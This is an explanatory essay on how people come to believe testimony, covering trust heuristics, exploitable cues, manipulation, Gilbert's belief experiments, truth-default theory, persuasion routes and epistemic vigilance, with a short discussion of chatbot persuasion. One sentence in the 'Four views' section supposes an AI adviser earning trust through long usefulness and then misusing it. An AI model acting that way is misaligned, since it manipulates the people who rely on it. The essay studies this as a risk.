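# Trust, Deference to Authority and the Power of AI to Change Beliefs

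## How people come to believe what others tell them

People get most of their beliefs from other people. They hear things from parents, teachers, doctors, newspapers, political and religious leaders and, lately, chatbots, and they mostly believe them without examining the reasons. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this habit is a weakness, but they agree that people depend on it heavily. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, cites the remark as common ground among philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else on the subject.

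People know their date of birth only because others told them. Nobody remembers being born, and a birth certificate only adds an official's word to the parents'. *The Epistemology of Testimony* (Lipton, 1998) lists other beliefs that people take from others, including the identity of their biological parents, the roundness of the earth and the fact that people think with their brains. Anyone with patience could gather some evidence for the shape of the earth, but few believers have. The safety of a medicine is harder to check. Someone who takes a blood pressure tablet has not read the trials, could probably not judge the statistics, and has no means of finding out what the tablet contains. The doctor who prescribed it relies in turn on journals, regulators and a manufacturer. Lipton points out that even a chemist who runs an experiment in person believes the labels on the bottles.

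*Epistemic Similarities Between Students' Scientific and Supernatural Beliefs* (Shtulman, 2013) asked 140 undergraduates at Harvard University and Occidental College why they believed in black holes, electrons, evolution, fluoride, genes and X-rays. Answers counted as evidential if they cited a fact that others could check, such as fossils of earlier species, and as deferential if they gave only the belief's source. One student believed in black holes because "I trust my physics teacher Mr. Murray". On average, 53% of the answers were deferential and 29% were evidential, and most of the rest appealed to intuition or personal experience. Only 22 of the 140 students gave evidential answers more often than any other kind.

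The students were still very confident in their beliefs, averaging 6.4 on a seven-point scale. They also thought more Americans shared the beliefs they held with complete confidence, rating agreement about 1.1 points higher, also out of seven, than for beliefs they held less firmly. They cited evidence only seven percentage points more often for the beliefs they were surest of. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, so a small link between confidence and citing evidence remains possible. The percentages may understate how often students had evidence, because the questionnaire captured only the reasons they bothered to write down and the coding was slightly strict. It counted "I'm a chemistry major" as deference, for example, and did not count having looked at DNA in a biology class as evidence.

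Ma, Payir and colleagues (2024) propose a theoretical model in which people come to believe in invisible things, including both oxygen and God, mainly through what others tell them. Direct experience, such as falling ill or needing air, may not be enough to explain the scientific beliefs. HKUST's *Others' words, not firsthand experience, shape scientific and religious belief formation*, a summary from Ma's university in Hong Kong, gives the example of a child who watches a relative fall ill. The child can see the illness but needs a parent to explain that a virus caused it.

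### Testimony, deference and trust

Testimony, in the broad sense used here, is anything a person comes to believe because someone or something else said it. Statements in court are testimony, but so are a bus timetable and a neighbour's remark that the shop has shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an influential stricter definition by C. A. J. Coady, on which a speaker testifies only if the statement really is evidence, the speaker is competent to make it, and it bears on an open question for people who need evidence. By that standard a quack's praise of a useless pill is not testimony, which makes the definition a poor fit for studying why patients believe quacks. Jennifer Lackey's alternative allows a second sense of the word, in which a communication is testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever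 the speaker meant by it.

Deference means adopting a belief because a source holds it, without judging the reasons for it oneself. A pupil who believes Pythagoras' theorem because the teacher stated it is deferring, and may be quite right to do so, while a classmate who follows the teacher's proof no longer needs to rely on the teacher's word.

Deference usually involves trust, which philosophers distinguish from mere reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes trust as an attitude that leaves a person open to betrayal. Someone whose shelf gives way under a vase may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the shelf. Karen Jones accordingly held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". To trust a speaker's word is, roughly, to expect that the speaker knows the matter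 and is telling the truth. A speaker can meet one of these conditions without the other, as an honest fool or a well-informed liar does. Trust also conflicts with checking. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, but then follows the whole way in another car to check, has stopped trusting the friend.

### Believing a doctor and obeying an officer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the idea of an epistemic authority with the example of a walker who learns that a plant is poison oak, either from a local man who knows a little about plants or from a botanist with a doctorate who studies that species. Both may be right, but the belief seems better founded if it comes from the botanist. Philosophers tend to reserve the term for someone who really does know better. For the psychology of belief, it is more useful to include any source whose word people treat as a reason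 to believe. Many problems with trust arise when people treat someone as an authority who doesn't know better.

A practical authority is a source whose orders people obey. The same person is often both a practical authority and a source whose claims people believe. For example, a ship's captain may announce that a storm is coming and order the passengers below. A passenger could obey the order while doubting the forecast, or believe the forecast but stay on deck to watch.

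The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a case from a book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses a certain drug. The patient is intimidated and agrees to take it to stay on good terms, but remains unconvinced that it is the best treatment. A patient who believed the doctor would also take the drug, so taking it is not enough to show belief. Similarly, an experiment on obedience does not by itself show what the people who obeyed came to think.

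### Heuristics and cues

People decide whose word to take mostly by heuristics, which are quick rules of judgement that stand in for a full evaluation. "Experts are usually right" is one. The philosopher Nguyen's 2022 address *Hostile Epistemology* gives another, for buying alcohol: the better the graphic design on the label, the worse the drink. The reasoning is that marketing people own many new companies and put their effort into labels, while makers who are obsessed with flavour do not care how the bottle looks. The rule saves a lot of research, but it also made Nguyen miss a very good local rye for years, whose label was well designed because the distiller's sibling was an artist.

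A cue is an observable sign, such as confidence, fluency or rank, from which people infer that a source is reliable. A lost driver who asks a woman walking a dog for directions, assuming that dog walkers live nearby, is using a cue. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts that what the source says is true. The dog is probably a good cue in a quiet village but a poor one on a beach in August, when many dog walkers are on holiday. Because validity depends on the setting, a person who relies on the same cue in a new setting may not notice that it has stopped working.

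Members of the early Royal Society, the scientific academy of seventeenth-century England, constantly took one another's word, despite their motto *Nullius in verba*, "on no man's word". According to the historian Steven Shapin, they used social rank to decide whom to trust. They thought a gentleman's freedom left him no motive to lie and his virtue committed him to the truth. Calling a gentleman a liar could also ruin the accuser. In a review of Shapin's book, Lipton complains that it pays too little attention to competence. Rank has the same limitation as a cue, because good birth might be some evidence of a man's honesty but is very little evidence that he read the instrument correctly. John Locke's list of things to weigh in a witness, from the same period, is broader. It includes integrity, the number and skill of the witnesses, the purpose of the author, whether the parts of the story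 agree, and whether anyone testifies to the contrary.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or by other means. A friend who shows a smoker the mortality figures is persuading, and so is a salesman who flatters a customer into buying a bigger car. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. The two overlap, since much manipulation is done in words. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with *rational* persuasion and with coercion.

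Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most proposals into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions, fits the trickery account but not the pressure account, and the reverse is true of nagging, which deceives nobody. The pressure account matters least for beliefs, because a teenager who nags for a new phone may get it without convincing anyone that the old one was inadequate.

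Some cases are hard to classify under any definition of manipulation, such as a surgeon who picks wording to steer a patient's choice. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to begin with one of them, so defenders argue that choosing some wording is unavoidable. The encyclopedia replies that bumping into people on a crowded subway is also unavoidable, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

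### How a trust heuristic can be exploited

A rule for trusting people is exploitable if it relies on a cue that usually goes with truth but that someone can produce without it. In Nguyen's stock example, people put their lives in the hands of someone who wears a lab coat and is in the right sort of medical room.

A hypothetical example shows how someone can exploit a cue that is usually reliable. In a certain town, people in white coats give patients advice 1,000 times a year, and the advice is sound 950 times. The coat's validity as a cue is therefore 95%, and a patient who simply believes people in white coats will do well. Then a man with no medical training buys a white coat and tells twenty people a year that his vitamin drip will cure their arthritis. The coat's validity across the town falls to 950 in 1,020, or about 93%. Hardly anyone would notice, and believing people in white coats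 would still be a good rule for nearly everyone, but the coat's validity is zero for the twenty people he advises.

A signal that is reliable on average, such as a doctor's coat, gives little protection to the people a fraudster targets. The fraudster wears the coat because patients trust people who wear one, and patients do so because real doctors wear them. If impostors came to outnumber real doctors among those wearing the coat, patients would presumably learn to ignore it, and honest doctors would suffer too.

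The twenty patients might have asked the fake doctor for a diploma, but he can print one. They might have called the institute named on it, but his cousin answers the phone there. Nguyen's general point is that an outsider who relies on an institution must still pick the right one, again by its outward signs. Some signs are harder to fake than others, though. A coat costs very little, while getting a false entry into the official register of doctors would take a lot of work and some luck. A patient therefore needs to know two separate things about a cue: how well it predicts the truth when nobody is faking it, and how much money and effort it would take to fake.

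Arthritis also suits the fraudster because the pain comes and goes, so some of his patients will feel better after the drip and tell their friends. Nguyen argues that people can get by with imperfect rules as long as they notice their mistakes and revise the rules, and that exploitation does the most damage when the mistakes stay hidden.

A speaker can mislead an audience without intending to. In Nguyen's account, a food company that tries many recipes and keeps whatever sells may end up with a product that exploits the human taste for sugar and salt, though nobody at the company set out to do that. Similarly, a speaker who kept only the phrases that convinced an audience could drift away from the truth without deliberately lying.

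### Four views of the habit

One view is that people believe a statement as they understand it and doubt it only afterwards, if they have the time and energy. Researchers who study epistemic vigilance, the mental processes by which people check messages and their sources for reasons to doubt, think that people start checking much earlier and are harder to fool than commonly thought. A third view, from philosophy, is that deference is reasonable for people who cannot check everything, and that others can exploit it even when the person who defers has done nothing foolish. The newest view is that an AI adviser could earn trust by being useful and right for a long time, and then misuse it.

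Evidence on several questions can help decide between accounts of how people come to believe what others tell them. Do children believe whatever their parents say, and followers whatever their leaders say, or are they selective? When a chatbot changes someone's mind, how much of the change comes from its arguments and how much from trust in the source? Does trust in AI rise and fall with its accuracy? Does a change of mind in an experiment carry over to ordinary life, where people can ignore the speaker or ask somebody else?

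## The view that people believe first and check later

Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, so a listener who finds that the statement is false must then undo that acceptance. Descartes thought that a listener first understands a statement without taking a position on it, then examines it, and then accepts or rejects it. Most people share Descartes' assumption that they can hear a claim and keep an open mind before deciding whether to believe it. As Mandelbaum (2014) notes, if a speaker announces that every sentence on a list is false and then reads the list aloud, it seems plausible that the audience will not automatically believe any of the sentences.

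Three centuries later, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert found a way to test the two accounts against each other. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library that holds millions of books, only a few of them fiction. A Cartesian librarian reads each new book and tags fiction red and non-fiction blue, so a book with no tag is one that nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian saves work by tagging only the fiction, but a new novel then looks like non-fiction until the librarian reads and tags it.

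Both librarians give the same answers once they have finished their work. But if someone interrupts them while they are classifying a new novel, the Cartesian does not know what it is, while the Spinozan calls it non-fiction. If Spinoza was right, doubting takes effort and believing does not, so people who are tired, hurried or distracted should believe more of what they hear.

### Interrupting people while they learn

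Gilbert and colleagues told 35 women at the University of Texas that they would be learning words of the Hopi language. A computer showed them 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so the students could not judge the statements from what they already knew. After most statements the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. At the end the students answered questions such as whether a twyrin was a doctor. They could answer that the statement was true, that it was false, that they had seen it but never learned which, or that they had not seen it.

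In a second experiment, 20 women watched a video of smiling men and learned which of them were really happy. The interruption was harder this time, because the women had to decide whether a tone was high or low. The table gives the share of items that participants later identified correctly.

| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements about words | 55% | 58% |
| False statements about words | 55% | 35% |
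| Sincere smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Insincere smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption made the students worse at remembering which statements were false but had no reliable effect on their memory for which were true, as Spinoza's account predicts. When asked about statements that had never appeared, they called 8% false and only 3% true, which suggests they weren't simply guessing "true" whenever they were unsure.

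For half of the smiles, the women learned whether the man was sincere before they saw his face, but this did not help them. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to put themselves on guard even when they know that the next thing they see will be false.

Their third experiment had no interruptions. Students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements about ten seconds earlier, with instructions to read them without judging them. Speed-reading a statement first made students a little more likely to call it true, which lowered their accuracy on false statements from 83.1% to 75.5% and raised it on true ones from 91.6% to 95.9%.

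These experiments were small. Each woman in the Hopi experiment saw only two false statements with an interruption, and each woman in the smile experiment saw only one insincere smile with both an interruption and an advance warning. This is weak evidence that warnings never help. Twelve points of the 20-point fall in the Hopi experiment came from students calling more false statements true. That share rose from 21% to 33%, which was just short of statistical significance. The other eight points went to answers such as "no information", which the Cartesian view predicts when people are interrupted.

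### Sentencing criminals on false evidence

*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone, reports experiments in which false statements affected people's decisions as well as their memories. Participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits.

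*Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a Read the Sequences essay on these experiments, gives the prison terms that participants recommended on a scale from 0 to 20 years. Distracted participants recommended an average of 11.15 years for the criminal whom the false statements made look worse and 5.83 years for the other. Undistracted participants recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years. The false statements made a difference of more than five years among distracted participants and one year among the rest. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much participants liked a college student.

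Real jurors face a similar task when a judge tells them to disregard something they have heard. Scientific American's *Your Brain on Trial* cites a 1999 review of studies with simulated jurors, which found that such instructions often fail. This only partly supports Gilbert, since a juror can reasonably believe a confession that was excluded because the police obtained it illegally.

Gilbert's sentencing result has not held up well in its original form. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) had 74 students in Brussels listen to crime reports read by a man and a woman, after telling them that everything one of the speakers said was false. Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* as they listened. The false statements swayed both groups about equally, by 0.48 standard deviations in the distracted group and 0.57 in the other. A second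 experiment, with 43 students, followed Gilbert's procedure much more closely. The false statements again swayed both groups, and the difference between them (1.35 against 1.00) was no larger than chance could easily produce. This experiment was small enough to have missed a modest effect of distraction, and the distracted students got only 18% of the digit trials right, so many may have paid the digits little attention.

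These results weaken Gilbert's explanation but make the bias look stronger. Undistracted students who knew exactly which speaker to ignore still let the false statements influence the sentences they gave. Pantazi and colleagues think the error happens in memory, after understanding. People remember a story's content but forget which parts were false, and a statement they have met before feels familiar and therefore true. When the researchers presented the statements one at a time, each labelled "true" or "false", the bias nearly vanished. On this account, someone could reject a claim on hearing it and come to believe it later, which is the reverse of the order Spinoza proposed.

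### Falsehoods that are worth remembering

In the Hopi experiment, the students learned almost nothing from being told that a statement was false. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this had produced Gilbert's result. By contrast, someone who learns that the statement "George owns a television" is false can picture George as an unusual and perhaps bookish man, and does not need to store the statement with a mental note that it is wrong.

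Hasson and colleagues showed 20 Princeton students a series of faces, each with a statement about the person and the word "true" or "false". Another group had already rated how much they could learn about a person from each statement if it was true and if it was false. When a statement was uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", interruption made students worse at remembering that it was false, as Gilbert had found. When a statement was informative if false, interruption had no effect on how well they remembered that it was false.

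A second experiment tested whether people can withhold belief. Sixteen students read a statement about a man in a photograph, for example that he thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought its meaning to mind. The students recognised words like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false and 698 if they had not yet been told. On Spinoza's account, they should have been as quick before being told as when they knew the statement was true. Sixteen people is a very small sample, though, and someone can recognise the word "optimist" quickly without believing that the man is one.

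In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier writes in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think* that people's first reaction to a sentence like "soft soap is edible" is to reject it. Gilbert's strict claim, that nobody can understand a statement without believing it, is therefore probably wrong. But people do seem to accept plausible statements by default when they have no knowledge of their own to set against them, as is often the case with testimony.

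### The truth default and the detection of lies

In *Truth-Default Theory*, a 2014 article, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people usually take others to be honest because the possibility of a lie does not cross their minds. This default does not depend on Gilbert's mechanism. People can become suspicious when, for example, the speaker has an obvious motive to lie or a shifty manner, the story contradicts itself or the known facts, or someone else warns them. If they then find enough evidence, they conclude that the speaker lied. Otherwise they tend to go back to believing. In Levine's theory, a warning can therefore put people on guard, whereas Gilbert thought that even an explicit warning might not stop them from accepting a falsehood at first.

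The best-known evidence is that people are bad at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

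Low accuracy alone does not show that people believe by default, because a habitually suspicious person could also score 54%. The gap between 61% and 47% is better evidence. If half of the statements are lies, those rates mean that judges believed about 57% of what they heard, a fairly mild bias towards belief. Levine argues that these experiments hide most of the default, because asking people to spot liars puts the idea of lying into their heads.

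People are bad at detecting lies partly because liars show few reliable signs. DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 review, *Cues to Deception*, examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had a weak link to deceit or none. Liars look at their listeners about as much as honest speakers do, for instance, although many people expect them to avoid eye contact. Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. When Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most had relied on what other people told them or on physical evidence, often days or months afterwards.

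Levine argues that believing others by default is efficient because most people are honest most of the time. When Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster (2010) surveyed 1,000 American adults, 60% said they had told no lies in the past 24 hours, and about 5% accounted for nearly half of the lies reported.

Simple arithmetic supports Levine. Suppose a woman hears 100 statements in a day and five of them are lies. If she believes them all, she is right about 95. If she judges each one and is as accurate as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, she will be right about 58 of the 95 true statements and two of the five lies, or about 60 in total. She will also mistake 37 true statements for lies. Gilbert and colleagues also allowed that accepting first "may be economical and it may be adaptive", so the two sides disagree more about how the default works than about its value.

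This defence has limits. The survey relied on people to report honestly how often they lie. More importantly, the average honesty of everyone a person talks to gives little protection when a swindler telephones, just as the general reliability of people in white coats did not protect the fake doctor's patients. The default also concerns whether speakers are lying, not whether they are mistaken. A neighbour who sincerely believes a mistaken theory about vaccines gives a listener no sign of deceit.

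### Two routes to persuasion

The idea that people believe by default does not explain why they believe one speaker more than another, or why they sometimes go through an argument line by line. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, both from the 1980s, address these questions. Both describe one way of being persuaded that takes effort and another that is easy.

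In Chaiken's model, people can process a message systematically, by examining its content and weighing the arguments, or heuristically, by applying a rule such as "experts are usually right" or "a long list of reasons means a strong case". People put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident enough for the purpose at hand. A shopper feels confident enough to choose biscuits almost at once, but may read for hours before choosing a mortgage. People can also process a message in both ways at once, so that an expert's name affects how they judge the arguments.

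Petty and Cacioppo call the laborious way the central route and the easy way the peripheral route. They use "elaboration" to mean how much a person thinks about the arguments, and treat it as a matter of degree. People take the central route only when they are both motivated and able to think about the arguments. Motivation depends largely on involvement, meaning how much the outcome matters to them, and partly on whether they enjoy thinking. Ability depends on knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that opinions formed by the central route last longer, stand up better to counter-arguments and predict behaviour better.

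Both theories predict that when involvement is low, people will agree more with an expert than with a non-expert, largely regardless of what either says. When involvement is high, agreement should depend mainly on the quality of the arguments, and the speaker's expertise should add little. Petty and Cacioppo add that at middling levels, expertise can affect whether people think about the arguments at all. An expert with poor arguments may then persuade less than a non-expert with the same arguments, because the audience listens to the expert more carefully.

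### The compulsory examination

Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the prediction in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They played University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that all final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Few students are likely to welcome this. The researchers varied three things.

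- **Involvement.** Some students heard that the university might bring in the examination the following year, so they would have to sit it themselves. Others heard that it might come in ten years' time, long after they had left.
- **Source.** The proposal came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor of education, or from a class at a local high school.
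- **Arguments.** The strong version used statistics and other evidence, for example that scores on standard achievement tests had stopped falling at universities that brought in the examination. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote. One of its arguments was that a friend of the author had taken such an examination and now held a prestigious academic post.

Each student heard one of the eight combinations and then rated the proposal. Students who might have to sit the examination favoured the proposal much more after strong arguments than after weak ones, and whether the author was the commission or the school class made little difference. Students who would never sit the examination favoured the proposal more if it came from the commission, and the quality of the arguments made little difference.

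Deference in this experiment depended on the stakes, since the students with something to lose did not simply take an eminent commission's word. But anyone could follow the arguments about examinations. A patient deciding whether to have heart surgery has a great deal at stake but usually cannot judge the trials. According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, people who are motivated to think about a question but unable to judge it will rely on cues, including the surgeon's rank. High stakes therefore protect people from bad expert advice mainly on subjects they understand.

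People who think hard may still be influenced by the source. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran (1994) had students read a review of a new telephone answering machine, either from *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine of product tests, or from sales staff at the discount chain Kmart. Students who thought their opinion would count for little relied on the source, while those who thought it would count for a lot relied on the arguments if these were clearly good or clearly bad. If the arguments were mixed, the source swayed them too, partly by affecting how favourably they read the evidence. Evidence on real questions is often mixed, so this result may be a better guide to ordinary life than the examination study.

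Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that persuasion has a single route, not two. In the standard experiments, the information about the source was short and came first, while the arguments were long and came later, so only motivated people got as far as the arguments. When they made the information about the source long and complicated, expertise persuaded highly involved people more than it persuaded others. They concluded that people weigh both the source and the arguments as evidence, and use whatever they have the energy to work through. Their argument does not overturn the 1981 results, but it undermines the idea that relying on an expert is always the lazy option.

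The word "strong" is also a problem, because researchers in this tradition choose their strong arguments by testing them on other students and keeping those that provoke mostly favourable thoughts. People taking the central route are therefore responding to arguments they find convincing, which need not be good arguments.

Researchers now apply both theories to chatbots. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, point out that a large language model can persuade people by either route, since it supplies reasons and counter-arguments as well as cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. They had 770 Italian adults each hold four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. People who reported changing their minds more tended to trust such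 systems more, but also to enjoy effortful thinking more. These are correlations, and they rely on people's own reports of how much their opinions changed. The link with effortful thinking fits the central route, on which people who think harder are easier to persuade if the arguments seem good to them.

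## The view that people check what they are told

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, think people monitor speakers and messages all the time, mostly without being aware of it. They raised a problem for Gilbert and for philosophers with similar views. If people believe by default and become suspicious only when something prompts them, they need some way of noticing the prompt. A customer who notices that a salesman has a motive to lie, or that his story has changed, must already have been paying attention to his motives and his story.

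Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without hesitation, but they keep track of where others are heading and pay closer attention to anyone who looks absent-minded or aggressive. Pedestrians can trust one another because they are all watching. Sperber and colleagues argue that it would likewise be too risky for people to trust what others tell them if they never checked it.

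### Why people listen at all

The main argument for this view comes from evolution. Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's seven authors, later wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), a book against the idea that people are gullible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he traces the argument to work by Richard Dawkins and a colleague on animal signals. Communication lasts only if both sides gain on average. If most signals were useless or harmful to the receiving animals, those animals would evolve to ignore them, much as cave animals can lose their sight.

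The main threat to human listeners is that speakers want something different from what they want. A listener wants the truth, while a speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, and a falsehood may do that better. Honest mistakes are a smaller threat. Other people are wrong no more often than the listener is, and they know things the listener doesn't, so even blind reliance on their competence could leave the listener better off.

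Checking what people say can make it worthwhile to listen to them. Suppose a forager hears 100 tips about where to find berries, 70 of them true. Each true tip she believes saves her an hour, and each false one wastes four. If she believes them all, she gains 70 hours and loses 120, so she would do better to ignore everybody. If she instead rejects 20 of the 30 false tips and mistakenly rejects 10 true ones, she gains 60 hours and loses 40. In general, if believing a true message brings a benefit *b* and believing a false one brings a loss *c*, believing everything is worthwhile only when the share of true messages is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), which is four-fifths in this case.

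Levine thinks believing people by default is usually safe because most speakers are honest. Sperber and colleagues agree that most communication is probably honest, but think this is partly because listeners check what they are told, which leaves fewer occasions when lying benefits the speaker. If they are right, speakers should be less honest when they have little fear of being caught.

Some animals communicate even with their enemies. Certain gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which shows the dogs that they are fit enough to escape. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal. A human foetus and its mother share far more interests, but the foetus has no reliable way to signal how much food it needs. Mercier says that both produce large amounts of hormones with opposing effects, which leave the food supply about where it would have been anyway.

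Like Levine's defence of the default, this argument is about averages. The forager still believes ten false tips, and all ten could come from one swindler. Sperber and colleagues also call several of their own assumptions "rather speculative".

### Open vigilance

Mercier thinks human evolution began with something close to general distrust, rather than with gullible people who slowly became more sceptical as liars took advantage of them. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something, because they live among animals they have little reason to trust. If the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was similar, people started out distrustful and later came to accept far more information from others. They could do so safely because they were getting better at checking it. Mercier calls this "open vigilance", to stress that the checks exist mainly to let more information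 in. Mercier admits that the starting point is a guess, because nobody knows exactly how those ancestors communicated.

The two pictures make different predictions about people who are too tired or distracted to check. Such people should believe more if scepticism is a late addition to a gullible mind, but should stop listening and keep their opinions if openness is the late addition. Mercier holds that research supports the second prediction, and cites two famous failed attempts to bypass people's judgement. The original claims about cinemas selling more Coca-Cola by flashing its name on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice were invented. During the Korean War, captors starved, beat and exhausted prisoners while making them read Mao, and converted almost none of them.

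The prisoners' resistance is weak evidence for this view. They had every reason to distrust the people who were beating them, so we can't infer much about what tired people believe when the speaker seems friendly. Gilbert's experiments with interrupted students are also evidence against it, at least for uninformative statements.

### Checking a claim against what one already believes

Mercier calls the most basic check "plausibility checking". Someone who hears that there is an elephant in the back garden has to think of elephants and the garden just to understand the sentence, and the two obviously don't go together. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little effort because listeners compare the claim only with the few beliefs they needed to understand it, rather than searching everything they know.

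Understanding still requires some provisional trust. In one of the paper's examples, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who thinks Joan is a badly paid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money". Andy understands her to mean that Joan is well off, even though this conflicts with what he thought, because it would be pointless to say only that Joan has some money, as most people do. He can then decide whether to believe Barbara. Sperber and colleagues allow that taking speakers seriously in this way may make people more inclined to believe them, which might explain some of Gilbert's results.

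When a claim conflicts with what a listener believes, the listener must reject the claim or revise the belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, the listener dismisses the claim. If a man who looks about twenty says he is 29, the listener corrects their guess about his age, because the man should know. The choice is harder when the listener is confident in both the belief and the speaker. Suppose a woman believes that Gil is a doctor, and a reliable friend tells her that Gil is only 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so she must doubt either that Gil is a doctor or what her friend said.

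People do change their minds despite this check, though it could in principle leave them stuck with whatever they believed first. In experiments where people estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then hear another person's estimate, they move towards it, but only about a third of the way on average. Someone who guessed 6,000 kilometres and then heard 4,500 would typically settle on about 5,500. In a well-known experiment, supporters of the Iraq War became more supportive after reading that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but Mercier knows of only one other such result, against dozens or perhaps hundreds of experiments in which good evidence moved people the right way.

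Checking whether a claim is plausible protects people least against lies that fit what they already think. A vitamin drip for arthritis sounds no stranger than many real treatments, and a patient without medical knowledge has nothing to compare it with.

### Judging who is speaking

A listener may still accept an implausible claim from someone trustworthy. Trust in a speaker's word rests on the speaker's competence and honesty, and Sperber and colleagues stress that both depend on the subject and the occasion. For example, a friend who knows a lot about Japanese prints is a good guide to them, but not when she is trying to sell one, because she then has a reason to mislead.

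In Mercier's account, people judge competence partly by who has had access to the facts, so they believe a friend who saw a mutual acquaintance last week over one who hasn't seen her for a year. They also judge it by past results, and take their computer problems to whoever fixed the last one. They judge goodwill by what the speaker stands to gain or lose. A brother's advice is usually safe to follow because a lie would damage the relationship, but nobody should trust his advice to fold when he is an opponent at poker.

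Tracking all this for every speaker and topic takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov (2006), in which people rated photographed faces for trustworthiness and attractiveness after seeing them either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The quick and unhurried ratings correlated at 0.73 for trustworthiness, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at 0.69 for attractiveness. People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness very quickly, but the experiment doesn't show that their judgements were correct.

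Mercier thinks that people are mostly good at judging whom to trust, and that when they go wrong they usually trust too little. Someone who refuses to lend a neighbour a drill never finds out what the neighbour might have lent in return. In 2010 there was little evidence on how well adults match their trust to the speaker and the topic, and Sperber and colleagues called this question the most urgent subject for research. They reported more evidence on young children, who already prefer informants who have been accurate.

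### Weighing arguments

A speaker who expects disbelief can offer reasons. In another of the paper's examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, but Barbara thinks he does. Andy would probably disagree if she said so, so she says instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept this on her word, or may have noticed it himself, and can infer that Steve has a girlfriend without relying on her judgement that he does.

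Sperber and Mercier go further and argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for such exchanges, to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate theirs. This would explain why people are so good at finding support for what they already think, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The bias is a serious fault when someone reasons alone but useful when they are arguing a case to others. When people disagree but want to reach the right answer, each can build the case for one side and examine the case for the other, which is less work than everyone building both. If a group agrees from the start, nobody examines its arguments, and its views tend to become more extreme.

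Mercier's best evidence that people respond to good arguments comes from logical and mathematical puzzles. Most people get these puzzles wrong at first and feel sure of their answer, yet change it quite readily when someone explains the right one. But these puzzles, unlike most medical questions, have proofs that an ordinary person can follow. When there is no such proof, people who respond more to reasons are also easier for a dishonest speaker to mislead with plausible, invented ones.

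### The record of mass persuasion

If people filter what they hear in these ways, attempts at mass persuasion should mostly fail. People who read an advertisement or a party leaflet can't judge the author's competence, suspect an ulterior motive, and can't argue back. Mercier therefore expects people to accept messages that fit what they already think and ignore the rest.

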